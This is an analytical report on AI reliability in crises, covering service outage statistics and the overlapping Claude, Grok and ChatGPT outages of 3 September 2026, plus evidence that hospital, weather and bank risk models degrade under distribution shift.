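Companies rarely explain their outages. Wu found no root cause in 95 percent of providers' status reports. When companies did give a cause, they blamed a cloud supplier in 27 percent of cases, a deployment or configuration change in 20 percent, lack of capacity in 19 percent, software bugs in 15 percent and network routing in 14 percent. If 95 percent of the 709 disruptions behind this breakdown also had no stated cause, these percentages are based on about 35 cases.

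Microsoft's engineers have studied the company's internal records, which are more complete. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) classified 156 serious incidents from April to June 2025. They attributed about 60 percent to the inference engine, the software that runs a model and returns its answers, and about 20 percent to infrastructure, such as faulty machines. But *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), also based on Microsoft's records, found that infrastructure was the main cause.

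Labelling may explain part of the disagreement. Ranganathan and colleagues classify a system running out of resources as an engine failure, but a shortage of computing capacity as an infrastructure failure. They label an incident with several causes by whichever comes first in the summary. An outage caused by a sudden rush of users could therefore fall into either category, so the share of incidents in each doesn't show how often surges cause outages. Most failures in the study were narrow, with about 96 percent of incidents affecting a single endpoint, meaning one address at which a model is available. A heat wave or a power cut would probably affect more than one.

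### The overlapping outages of 3 September 2026

On Thursday 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had problems at the same time for at least half an hour. Outages are common, but it is unusual for all three to go down at once, as Walker (2026) remarked that morning in *Widespread AI outage underway*. The times below are in Pacific Time and come mainly from WIRED. The time OpenAI closed its incident comes from Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

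| Service | Began | Ended | Company's stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 | 9:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 6:30 | 10:05 | Outage at its Memphis compute centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 | Fix in place 8:17, incident closed 9:55 | A routing error |

All three were failing from 7:43 until OpenAI's fix at 8:17. The overlap was 93 minutes if counted until Claude recovered at 9:16, when OpenAI's incident was still open.

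The start times are approximate. Notebookcheck noted that complaints on Downdetector rose before the official entries appeared, and it lists a separate 19-minute incident with one Claude model that began at 5:37. It is therefore unclear whether Claude or Grok failed first. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* found no incident in Google's records to match some reports that Gemini also went down.

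A shared cause is most plausible for Claude and Grok. SpaceXAI, the company now behind Grok, said its Memphis centre had failed and apologised to its "impacted compute partners", but did not name them. Anthropic leases capacity in Memphis. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) gives the price as $1.25 billion a month for the Colossus 1 data centre. The two services failed within minutes of each other, and both companies blamed infrastructure.

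But Anthropic did not say whose infrastructure it meant. Constantin, citing Bloomberg, also reports that SpaceX leased out Colossus 1 because it had trouble making the site work for its own models. Claude and Grok may therefore have been running in different buildings, and SpaceXAI did not say which building failed.

There is less evidence about the cause of ChatGPT's outage. Some coverage blamed a failure in a Microsoft Azure region in the eastern United States, but Notebookcheck found no entry for that region in Azure's incident history for the day. WIRED noted that Amazon Web Services and Cloudflare, two other large infrastructure companies, had not reported outages either.

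Tauschek (2026), in *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*, raised another possibility, which nobody has confirmed. When one service fails, people switch to another, and software automatically resends failed requests or redirects them to a different provider. The extra traffic might then overload the next service. This explanation doesn't fit ChatGPT's outage especially well, because OpenAI blamed routing and ChatGPT appears to have far more users than the services that failed before it. Downdetector's US reports peaked at more than 35,000 for ChatGPT, about 1,400 for Claude and about 1,200 for Grok.

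The idea fits Gemini better. Tauschek cites third-party measurements, reported by Ars Technica, that show failures at Gemini from about 7:45 to 8:15 Pacific Time, almost exactly when ChatGPT's routing error was keeping users out. A shared fault could also explain the timing. So could users mistakenly reporting the wrong service, though that would not explain failures in automatic tests.

The overload theory has precedents. In June 2024, ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity were down on the same morning, and Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) attributed Perplexity's outage to a surge in requests. Outside AI, when Facebook and WhatsApp went offline for several hours in October 2021, the messaging service Telegram gained about 70 million users in a day, and some users found it slow.

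Published accounts of the 3 September outages contain no post-mortem from any of the three companies. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) concluded that public information had not established a common cause. The lack of a post-mortem is common, as Chu and colleagues found one for only about 6 percent of incidents.

### How often chance alone would do this

A calculation can show whether three services failing together needs any special explanation. Suppose each service has n outages a year, each lasting d hours, and that they fail independently. Each is then down for a fraction nd/8760 of the year, there being 8,760 hours in a year. A triple overlap begins when one service fails while the other two are already down. The three services have 3n outages a year between them, and each has a chance of (nd/8760)² of starting when both of the others are down,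 so

triple overlaps per year = 3n(nd/8760)²

With 20 outages a year of 3 hours each, the formula gives one triple overlap about every 355 years, but with 100 outages a year it gives one in less than 3 years. The number of overlaps grows with the cube of the number of outages, so five times as many outages produce 125 times as many overlaps.

The same calculation can use a separate outage rate and average duration for each company. With Wu's counts for Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, it gives one triple overlap in about 3.3 years, or a 43 percent chance of at least one during the 22 months that the registry covers, so 3 September was unremarkable by that standard. The published uptime figures make such an overlap look much rarer. At 99.4 percent, claude.ai would be down for about 53 hours a year, close to the 60 hours in the 355-year case. Whether the day looks like a rare coincidence therefore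 depends mainly on whether a partial failure counts as an outage.

The formula also assumes that outages are spread evenly over the week, but Chu and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic had significantly more incidents on weekdays than at weekends, and that failures peaked between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific Time. Outages at services with the same busy hours will overlap more often than the formula predicts, even if nothing else connects the services. This is the covariance effect again, with busy hours taking the place of difficult demands.

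If a share s of all outages falls in a fraction f of the week, the number of triple overlaps grows by a factor of

s³/f² + (1 − s)³/(1 − f)²

The 40 working hours from Monday to Friday are 24 percent of the week. If half of all outages fell in those hours (an illustrative figure), three outages would overlap about 2.4 times as often as they would if outages were spread evenly across the week.

| Outages at each service | One triple overlap, outages spread evenly | One triple overlap, half of outages in working hours |
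|---|---|---|
| 20 a year of 3 hours (illustrative) | 355 years | 147 years |
| 100 a year of 3 hours (illustrative) | 2.8 years | 1.2 years |
| Wu's counts (measured) | 3.3 years | 1.4 years |

If a problem in Memphis took down both Claude and Grok, the only coincidence left to explain is the overlap with OpenAI's disruption. Claude and Grok were down together for 2 hours and 46 minutes. At the rate in Wu's registry, an OpenAI disruption would overlap a period of that length about one time in twelve.

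Pairs of services should fail together far more often. Wu's counts imply about 14 overlaps a year between OpenAI and Anthropic, so it was not unusual when LADbible's *ChatGPT and Claude down for users in global outage* (2026) reported both down on the same day in April 2026. In the older records, ChatGPT had an outage on 11 percent of all days, but on 24 percent of the days when Claude had one. The two shared 7 outage days, compared with about 3 expected if their outages were independent. Chu and colleagues concluded that there was no correlation between providers, and the numbers are too small to prove them wrong. Some of the excess could also come from outages clustering on weekdays, since independent outages that all fell on weekdays would produce between 4 and 5 shared days.

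For a hospital, whether its own AI service is down during a crisis matters more than how many services are down. An outage can also coincide with a crisis by chance. Based on Anthropic's counts in Wu's registry, an eight-hour crisis unrelated to the company has a 19 percent chance of overlapping a disruption somewhere in its developer services. If there were 20 three-hour outages a year, the chance would be 2.5 percent. Even at the lower figure, a hospital with ten such crises a year would have one coincide with an outage about every four years, on average.

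### From a crisis to an outage

Crises can also bring AI services down, and heat is the clearest documented example. On 19 July 2022, when London passed 40°C for the first time on record, cooling failed at both data centres of Guy's and St Thomas', one of the largest hospital trusts in England. Staff went back to pen and paper, and the trust needed weeks to restore all its systems. A second data centre is the standard protection against losing the first, but the same heat affected both. Google and Oracle had cooling failures at London data centres on the same day.

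The systems that failed at Guy's and St Thomas' were ordinary hospital software. An AI tool on the same machines would have failed too, along with the records staff needed to work without it, so the case is an example of a common-cause failure during a crisis.

*Grid emergencies* are so far more a legal possibility than a documented cause of AI outages. A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, requires large new electricity users, including data centres, to install equipment that lets grid operators cut them off when the operators would otherwise have to black out other customers. It applies to sites of 75 megawatts or more that connect after 2025. A data centre with enough generators can keep running when it is cut off, and an AI company can move work to another region.

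Data centres already disconnect from the grid automatically. In July 2024, a power line fault in northern Virginia caused about 60 of them to switch to backup power almost at once, which removed some 1,500 megawatts of demand. The equipment was designed to protect itself this way, and the main worry afterwards was the stability of the grid. Power failures are not among the main causes of outages in Wu's registry, although some may be among the cases that companies blamed on a cloud supplier. A power cut can also stop a tool from working when the tool itself still has electricity, as happened with Waymo's driverless cars in San Francisco in December 2025.

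War has damaged data centres directly. In March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, drones struck two Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Banks and payment companies in the area lost services. Cloud companies design each region to survive the loss of one site, but this attack hit more than one. Any AI tool that ran only in that region was at risk just when local hospitals might have had to treat casualties.

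Surges in use cause outages, but most documented cases didn't start with an emergency. Capacity was the stated cause in about a fifth of the explained cases in Wu's registry. *Claude AI outages highlight ongoing internet infrastructure challenges* reports that Anthropic attributed its outages in early 2026 partly to a rapid rise in demand. That rise came from Claude's popularity. An earthquake or an epidemic could overload a service in the same way if millions of people asked a chatbot for help at once, though a regional disaster would add little to a global service's traffic. A specialised tool with a fixed allowance of computing power is more vulnerable, and a single multi-vehicle crash could use up the imaginary emergency department's allowance.

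Suppliers and governments can also withdraw a working service, and are more likely to do so in a conflict. In September 2025, during the war in Gaza, Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after reports that the unit used them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. In February 2026, the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after a dispute over military uses, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon. The United States attacked Iran the next day. Unlike a sudden cut-off, a phase-out gives users time to prepare a fallback.

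A government can also cut off every foreign AI service at once by shutting down the internet. Iran's government did this to most of its population in June 2025, during its war with Israel. The crisis and the outage had the same cause, and people there who relied on a hosted model would not have been helped by switching to another foreign provider.

These cases show that crises can cause outages, but most involve a crisis that covers a whole city or country. Many of the crises an emergency department faces are much smaller, such as a motorway pile-up, which has no effect on a data centre a thousand miles away. In a local crisis, the likely weak points are the hospital's own network, power and computing allowance, and the distant service should fail at its usual rate.

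### Outages on ordinary days

Many of the largest outages on record began with routine work. Tauschek describes several of them:

- In February 2017, an Amazon operator entered a wrong value while removing some servers and took out far more of them than intended.
- In October 2021, a maintenance command disconnected Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.
- In June 2025, Google Cloud distributed a policy update with blank fields around the world within seconds, which set off a software defect. Some Cloudflare services failed as well, because they depended on storage affected by the Google outage.
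- In October 2025, a fault in Amazon's automatic system for managing internet addresses led to more than 14 hours of trouble and disrupted ChatGPT, among other services.
- In November 2025, a change to database permissions at Cloudflare doubled the size of a file, which then crashed the company's traffic software.

All five outages happened on weekdays, and none was triggered by an emergency. Tauschek chose them to show how small faults spread, so they are not a random sample. But they are consistent with Wu's breakdown, in which configuration changes, bugs and routing account for about half of the explained disruptions.

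If changes cause many outages, crises could make outages rarer, because engineering teams often stop making changes when a failure would be especially damaging. Retailers do this before the Christmas season. An AI company that froze its updates during a crisis it knew about, such as a national emergency, would remove one of its main sources of failure during the freeze.

The weekday pattern should also help some hospitals, because a department is likely to have its full staff and senior doctors in the building at eleven on a Tuesday morning. But Pacific Time working hours run from four in the afternoon until midnight in London. An American service that fails most often at its busiest time would therefore most often go down in the evening for a London hospital, when fewer specialists are on duty. Under the covariance formula, the same outages could help some hospitals and harm others.

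Wu's data allow a nearly direct test of whether AI outages coincide with crises, though only in one market. When cryptocurrency prices fall sharply, lending systems force the sale of borrowers' collateral, so a wave of forced sales is a sign of a crisis. If such crises brought AI services down, forced sales should be unusually common during outages. Wu counted 329 forced sales during 156 outages at Anthropic and OpenAI, compared with the 1,303 expected from the average at the same hours on nearby days.

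That is weaker evidence against a link than it looks, because forced sales come in bursts and a few bad days can dominate the comparison. In a smaller set of 29 outages with a full set of comparison periods, the ratio was 0.75, with a 95 percent range from 0.16 to 3.04. The test therefore found no sign that market crises cause AI outages, but it could have missed a fairly large effect.

How much an outage matters also depends on whether the work can wait. A programmer can usually finish a job a few days late, but a patient with a bleed in the brain needs a scan read that day. Wu studied traders who release new automated programs on the Ethereum blockchain. On the day of an eight-hour AI disruption, the number who released one fell by about a third, while the programs they had already released kept trading. By the third day, releases appeared somewhat above normal, which may mean traders were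 catching up, although the rebound could be chance.

### Why outages in crises get more attention

Outages that coincide with a crisis are far more likely to reach the news than outages that don't. Suppose that crises take up 5 percent of the time and an AI tool fails at the same rate in crises as outside them. Out of 100 outages, 5 would then happen in crises. If someone writes up 90 percent of the outages in crises but only 15 percent of the others, the public record will contain 4.5 from crises and about 14 from ordinary times. Nearly a quarter of the recorded outages would come from crises. A reader who took the record at face value would conclude that the tool fails six times as often in crises, even though the true rates are equal.

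Overlapping outages also draw more attention. Notebookcheck counted 36 incidents on OpenAI's status page for July 2026 and 19 for August, few of which made headlines. It attributed the attention paid to the 3 September outages to several providers failing at once.

Status pages reduce this bias because companies post many incidents that no journalist would cover, but each company decides what to post. IsDown warns that a provider with more listed incidents may just be more open about them. For January 2026 it lists 24 incidents at Anthropic, 14 at OpenAI and none at xAI or Google's Gemini. The zeros may be accurate, but Wu's registry has 61 disruptions for xAI and 37 for Google over 22 months. Downdetector uses reports from users instead, so its counts depend on how many people are awake, using the service and willing to report a problem. It will tend to miss an outage at four in the morning,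 even if an emergency department is relying on the service.

### What data would settle it

A useful dataset would record whether the AI tool was working and whether the hospital was in crisis, for every hour at many hospitals. Each hospital should test the tool itself, for example by sending it a known scan every few minutes, because the supplier's status page may be late or incomplete. Researchers could then compare the outage rate in crisis hours with the rate at the same hour and day of the week in ordinary times. Matching the times matters because crises and outages may both be more common on, say, weekday afternoons.

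The definition of a crisis must not depend on whether the AI tool is working. If a hospital counts an hour as a crisis whenever unread scans pile up, every long outage will seem to coincide with a crisis, because the outage caused the backlog. The number of patients arriving or ambulances on their way would be a better measure. To find out whether crises cause outages, researchers should also count only outages that begin after the crisis does.

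A single hospital would need years to tell whether its AI tool fails more often during crises. Suppose that 5 percent of its hours are crises and the tool has 100 outages a year. If the two are unrelated, about 5 outages a year will begin during crises. If crises double the rate, about 10 will. The hospital would need to see roughly 10 or more to rule out luck, and even with the doubled rate it would have only about an even chance of seeing that many in one year. With 20 outages a year, the expected counts would be 1 and 2, and the hospital would need about five years to have the same chance.

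Pooling data from many hospitals would speed this up, but not in proportion to the number of hospitals. When a supplier fails, every hospital that rents its tool has the same outage, so a hundred such hospitals would provide a hundred records of crises but only one record of the supplier's outages. The study would need to cover several suppliers and record the cause of each outage, since the remedy depends on the cause. Wu's registry could be a starting point for the supplier data, once someone matches it with hospitals' own records of their crises.

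## Distribution shift: whether AI gets worse in unusual conditions

The premise that AI tools fail more often in crises covers both outages and silent increases in wrong answers. Status pages don't record wrong answers, so testing for an increase requires studies that measure the same tool's errors in ordinary and unusual conditions.

The most useful measurement is a ratio:

crisis-to-ordinary ratio = error rate in crisis conditions / error rate in ordinary conditions

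A ratio of 1 means crises make no difference to the tool's failure rate. The imaginary tool in the earlier example failed on 1 percent of ordinary scans and 20 percent of crisis scans, so its ratio was 20. Real ratios are hard to find because most studies give one accuracy figure for a whole period.

### Why a model fitted to the past errs more in rare conditions

Developers fit a model by adjusting it to minimize its average error on a large set of past cases. Rare cases barely affect that average. If one scan in 10,000 shows a particular injury, a model can get every such scan wrong and lose only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. The model also has few examples of a rare case to learn from, compared with thousands of a common one, so its answer depends on how it happens to extend the patterns it learned from other cases. Two models that agree on everyday scans may extend those patterns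 differently.

The way developers score errors can make this worse. Many AI weather models minimise squared error, and the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. If tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 32°C or 40°C, and the local record is 38°C, the best forecast by this standard is 36°C, even though there is an even chance of a record. A model that always makes this kind of forecast will therefore predict too few records.

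Some cases, such as blurred scans, are harder for everyone. If a crisis brings more of them, the tool's error rate will rise even if its training data included plenty of blurred scans. The ratio reflects both this effect and distribution shift.

### What can shift

A model learns from pairs of inputs x and outcomes y. *Dataset shift*, as *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* defines it, is a difference between the joint probability distribution of x and y in training and in use. That distribution has two factors:

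P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

In *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) call a change in the inputs, P(x), "data drift" and a change in how outcomes depend on those inputs, P(y|x), "concept drift". An influx of injured children changes P(x) but doesn't change what a fracture looks like.

Concept drift occurs when the same input starts to lead to a different outcome. A hazy pattern in both lungs had many possible causes in 2019, but in April 2020 the most likely was COVID-19. Changes in hospital procedures can also cause concept drift. If a hospital runs short of beds, it may send home patients it would have admitted a month earlier, and a model that predicts admissions will be wrong about them. Training the model on more data from before the change won't help, because the old relation between input and outcome no longer holds.

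People who supply the data can also change their behaviour, which may alter both factors at once. In April 2020, emergency attendances in the UK fell by 57 percent from a year earlier. At the hospital that Duckworth and colleagues studied, fewer patients walked in and fewer came with wounds, so the remaining patients were older and more likely to need admission. Staff decisions also affect the data. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines a risk score for US veterans that accepts "no result" as a value for some blood tests. A missing test may normally mean that a doctor saw no need for one, but when clinics close it may mean only that the patient stayed at home.

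Introducing an AI tool can itself cause distribution shift. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* points out that a new algorithm may change medical practice, so that new data differ from the algorithm's training data.

### Hospital models during COVID-19

The best-known case involves a tool that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool comes from Epic, a supplier of hospital record systems. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted its alerts before and after the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases. The share of patients the tool flagged each day rose from 9 percent three weeks before to 21 percent three weeks after. The daily number of alerts rose from 953 to 1,363, even though the hospitals had 35 percent fewer patients. The University of Michigan's hospital paused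 the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many.

Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, which removed many of their healthier patients. That would raise the percentage of patients with alerts even if the tool were working as before, but it wouldn't raise the total number of alerts. The extra 410 alerts a day came from sicker patients, false alarms or both. Many patients were in danger, as more than a quarter of those in hospital with COVID-19 in the first wave went to intensive care or died. Wong and colleagues didn't measure how many alerts were correct, so their study shows a much heavier workload but gives no error ratio.

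For missed cases, the ratio couldn't have been high anyway. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in 2023, where the first version of the tool caught only 14.7 percent of sepsis cases within a six-hour window. A tool that misses 85.3 percent of cases in ordinary conditions can't have a ratio above 1.17, because it can't miss more than 100 percent. A low ratio may therefore mean that a tool is robust or that it performs poorly even in ordinary conditions.

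Kolla and colleagues measured errors in the veterans' score, which estimates a patient's chance of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. They applied the same formula, fitted to 2016 data, to more than 5 million veterans each year and calculated the share of these outcomes that occurred outside the highest-scoring group. That share hardly changed before the pandemic. It rose from 49.8 percent in 2019 to 52.0 percent in 2020, though this rise could be due to chance. Refitting the model without the inputs that had shifted most did not reduce the loss in performance.

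The emergency-department model that Duckworth and colleagues built at Southampton General Hospital did somewhat worse after the first UK lockdown began. When a patient arrives, it predicts whether the hospital will admit them. They fitted it to 40,309 visits, then tested it on 37,367 later visits before the lockdown and 4,726 after it began. Their main measure, the AUROC, is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen admitted patient higher than a randomly chosen discharged one. The AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.826, so the model ranked 14.4 percent of such pairs wrongly before the lockdown and 17.4 percent afterwards, about 1.2 times the earlier rate.

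Some models didn't deteriorate by this measure. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested models for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury at two German hospitals and found no significant fall in AUROC during the pandemic and no surge in alerts. Calibration, the match between predicted risks and actual frequencies, did shift for sepsis and delirium. The researchers were testing their own models, and some of the researchers worked for a health-software company. But *Stage Migration, Treatment Patterns, and Machine Learning-Based Prediction of 12-Month Mortality* also found stability in a model of deaths from lung cancer, which kept its calibration across the COVID-19 period.

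A model can get worse even when its AUROC stays steady. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* describes models that predicted deaths after surgery, which happened in about 1 percent of cases. For some models, the AUROC hardly changed during the pandemic, but the trade-off between catching deaths and raising false alarms got drastically worse. This objection applies less to the German study, which also compared how much the models would help doctors' decisions and found no change. In *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024) fitted different types of models to 102,666 surgical cases from 2014 to 2019. All the types deteriorated under the pandemic's changes, and giving more weight to recent data didn't help.

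A model's performance can fall just as much in ordinary years. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* reports on a sepsis model that researchers fitted to intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 and applied to patients from 2017–2019. Per 100 patients, it missed one more of the 11 who had sepsis and raised seven more false alarms among the other 89. Its performance fell more than that of the veterans' score did in the pandemic, and most of the decline could have built up without anyone declaring a crisis.

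Most of these tools are old. The veterans' score is a logistic regression, and the Southampton model is a collection of decision trees. Epic has since updated its sepsis model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 for the second version at four US health systems, though it still produced many false alerts. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) got an AUROC of 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score and 0.62 when they counted every prediction. That difference is far larger than the pandemic's effect at Southampton, so a hospital checking whether a tool has got worse has to count errors the same way in both periods.

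For tools that read scans, the closest evidence on unusual conditions comes from moving them between hospitals. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review in which 81 percent of 86 radiology algorithms lost accuracy on images from elsewhere, and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 on an AUROC-type scale. Different scanners, imaging protocols and patients all contributed. Borrowed scanners or transferred patients might have a similar effect in a crisis.

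### Weather models and record-breaking extremes

Weather is a good subject for this test because record-breaking weather is by definition outside past experience, and forecasters soon learn what happened. AI forecasts can also be compared with those from physics-based models, a strong alternative that calculates the weather from equations for the atmosphere. Most AI models instead learn to predict it from decades of past observations.

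*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, a physics-based model run by the European weather centre ECMWF. It counts any value outside the 1979–2017 range for its place and calendar month as a record. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, many of them from the same events in neighbouring places.

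Across all weather in 2020, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES, but for record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors at almost every forecast range. The AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft cap. The AI models also tended to make errors on the same events, so one may be a poor backup for another.

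The cap isn't absolute. GraphCast forecast Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, perhaps because similar storms had occurred elsewhere. Results vary a lot between events. In a talk on the study, Zhang and colleagues noted that AI models did well on the 2021 North American winter storm but worse than HRES on that year's Pacific Northwest heatwave. KIT (2026), Zhang's university in Karlsruhe, lists adding simulated extremes to the training data as one possible remedy.

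A later paper by Biegert, the same Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, complicates this result. It counts false alarms as well as misses in forecasts for 2022, made one to ten days ahead. Each cell below gives the share of actual records that the model missed, then the share of its forecast records that never happened.

| Model | Heat | Cold | Wind |
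|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 47% / 65% | 49% / 46% | 62% / 62% |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 82% / 50% | 94% / 43% | 96% / 76% |
| GraphCast (AI) | 70% / 50% | 70% / 37% | 91% / 68% |
| Aurora (AI) | 73% / 29% | 65% / 22% | 90% / 36% |

HRES missed fewer records partly because it forecast so many. It forecast about one and a half times as many heat records as occurred. Testing only on days when a record was broken ignores false alarms, so it favours models that forecast records too often. When Biegert and colleagues used a score that penalised false alarms more than misses, the AI models did better at longer ranges. All the models carried similar amounts of information about extremes, although Pangu-Weather consistently carried the least. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) found GraphCast and Fuxi the most informative in most settings,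 after correcting for each model's tendency to forecast too high or too low.

The crisis-to-ordinary ratio has the same problem. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a 10 percent chance of a record on each of 100 days, and records are set on ten of them. The forecaster will seem badly wrong on each of those ten days. Similarly, if a hospital identifies crises by how badly they turned out, even a perfectly calibrated tool will look worse in them. As in a study of outages, the hospital should define crises by something it knows beforehand.

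Still, misses and false alarms rarely do equal harm. A city that opens cooling centres for a heatwave that never comes wastes some money, but people may die if a heatwave arrives without warning. HRES may therefore have been the better choice for a city planning for heatwaves in 2022, despite its many false alarms.

The newest models avoid much of this problem by producing an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts that shows the range of likely outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two such models, WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. Depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made, 39 to 45 percent of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 9 to 21 percent for the two AI ensembles.

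Three days ahead, WeatherNext2's probability forecasts scored 23 percent better than the physics ensemble's for temperatures in the hottest tenth, and 24 percent better for record heat. So the AI model kept its full lead in unprecedented heat. Only the physics ensemble became noticeably less reliable. Temperatures in the hottest tenth occurred 1.14 times as often as it forecast, and record heat 1.48 times as often.

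This is good evidence against the idea that AI must do worse than the alternative in unprecedented conditions. But it covers only one year and only temperature, which is easier to study than storms or extreme rain. A standard statistical correction also reduced the physics ensemble's misses to 9–16 percent, though the AI models still did better on other scores. The result also depends on the reference data. Against another reconstruction of the year's weather, the physics ensemble gave better probabilities of records at some forecast ranges. Against readings from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models again did better, but 50 to 52 percent of records exceeded all of their forecasts, compared with 62 to 63 percent for the physics ensemble.

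### Bank risk models in 2008 and 2020

Bank risk models have a target error rate, which makes the ratio easier to estimate. Each day a large bank estimates its *value at risk*, a trading loss that it should exceed on only 1 percent of days. A day with a larger loss is a breach.

Many banks estimate market risk with a method called historical simulation. They apply each day's market movements from the past few years to the current portfolio and find the loss that only 1 percent of those days would exceed. A day with a larger loss than this estimate is called a breach. After several calm years, the method has only calm days to draw on. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, studied five large US banks, three of which used the standard version. The banks had almost no breaches before June 2007, then far too many, in clusters, during the financial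 crisis. Over the whole period, the breach rates of four of the five banks were not significantly different from 1 percent, so anyone who checked only the long-run average would have thought those four models were sound.

A later paper, *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2017), found that the estimates became too cautious again after the crisis. *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) counted 57 breaches at nine of the most important US banks in the first quarter of 2020, or 6.3 per bank. A model on target would have had about 0.6 breaches in the quarter's 62 trading days, so the banks had about 10 times as many as expected. The ratio must have been higher in March, when most of the breaches happened.

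The conditions were extreme. On 12 March 2020, the VIX, an index of expected stock-market volatility, rose by 24.9 points. During the 2008 crisis, it rose by more than 7 points on only 1 percent of days. Abboud and colleagues also ran simpler models on a mixed portfolio of shares and bonds. The best of them had 6 breaches in the quarter. A version that used week-old data and settings from 2019 had 11, so fresh data helped, but 6 was still far too many.

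They concluded that the market was mainly to blame, not the models. That may be fair to the models' builders, but it doesn't help a bank that relied on them. Many banks also had breaches at the same time, as the Bank of England's *Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach* (2020) noted for the UK. US regulators then excluded breaches from 6 to 27 March, the weeks in which the models did worst, when setting the banks' capital requirements. This prevented a $3.3 billion increase in those requirements.

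These are older statistical methods, and few people would describe historical simulation as AI. But even a sophisticated modern model would lack examples of a crash if it were fitted only to calm markets.

### What the ratios imply for joint failure

The available ratios are far apart:

| Tool and type of error | Ordinary | Crisis | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' score, bad outcomes missed (measured) | 49.8% | 52.0% | 1.04 |
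| Southampton model, pairs ranked wrongly (calculated from measured AUROC) | 14.4% | 17.4% | 1.2 |
| US banks, days with a breach (target, then measured) | 1% | 10% | 10 |
| Imaginary scan reader (illustrative) | 1% | 20% | 20 |

The difference between hospitals and banks probably reflects how much each crisis differed from past experience. Most patients at Southampton in April 2020 had illnesses that were in the training data, while markets moved in ways that rarely appeared in the banks' data. A motorway pile-up would be closer to the hospital case because it brings many familiar injuries at once, but a new disease could be closer to the bank case.

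In the 95/5 example, with the other illustrative figures unchanged, a ratio of 1.2 means that the tool and the doctors both fail on 0.125 percent of scans, only 3 percent more than the product rule predicts. A ratio of 10 raises joint failure to 0.345 percent, about twice what the rule predicts for that ratio. If AI tools behave like the Southampton model, distribution shift adds little to joint failure, even though the doctors do much worse in a crisis.

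Some warnings about AI assume a high ratio. *The Flattening* (Hatmi, 2026), a student essay, simulates an organisation of 200 people in which the AI's range of competence shrinks just as a shock hits. Average errors fall by 38 percent and the worst quarterly losses rise by 56 percent. The simulation usefully illustrates what a high ratio could do, but it assumes the link between shock and failure, so it can't be evidence that the link exists.

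### Why silent degradation may never trigger the fallback

Staff take over when someone decides that the tool has failed. Firms often define an intolerable failure as an outage longer than a set number of hours. The lender's credit-scoring model in Shelby's example never meets that definition, because the service is "continuously available and continuously wrong". The lender therefore never asks its staff to assess loans by hand, even if they could do it very well.

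The lender could check the scores against actual defaults, but those may take months or years to appear. The veterans' score can be checked after 90 days, but the first wave of an epidemic can pass in that time. Banks are unusual in that they learn of a breach almost at once. *Evaluating Banks’ Value-at-Risk Models during the COVID-19 Crisis* (2023) found that breaches in the previous ten business days help to predict new ones, so a bank can treat a breach as a warning about the following days.

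Inputs are available sooner than outcomes. In March 2020, the mix of patients at Southampton had clearly changed before the model's accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount, so an alarm on the inputs would have given early warning. But the alarm would also go off when the inputs shift and the model stays accurate, and a hospital that switched to manual work each time would often stop using a tool that still worked.

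The direction of the errors also affects whether people notice them. Michigan's nurses noticed a problem because the alerts kept interrupting them. If the sepsis tool had instead begun to miss patients with the new disease, the nurses would have received fewer alerts than usual. The AI models in Biegert and colleagues' comparison erred in this less noticeable direction by forecasting too few records.

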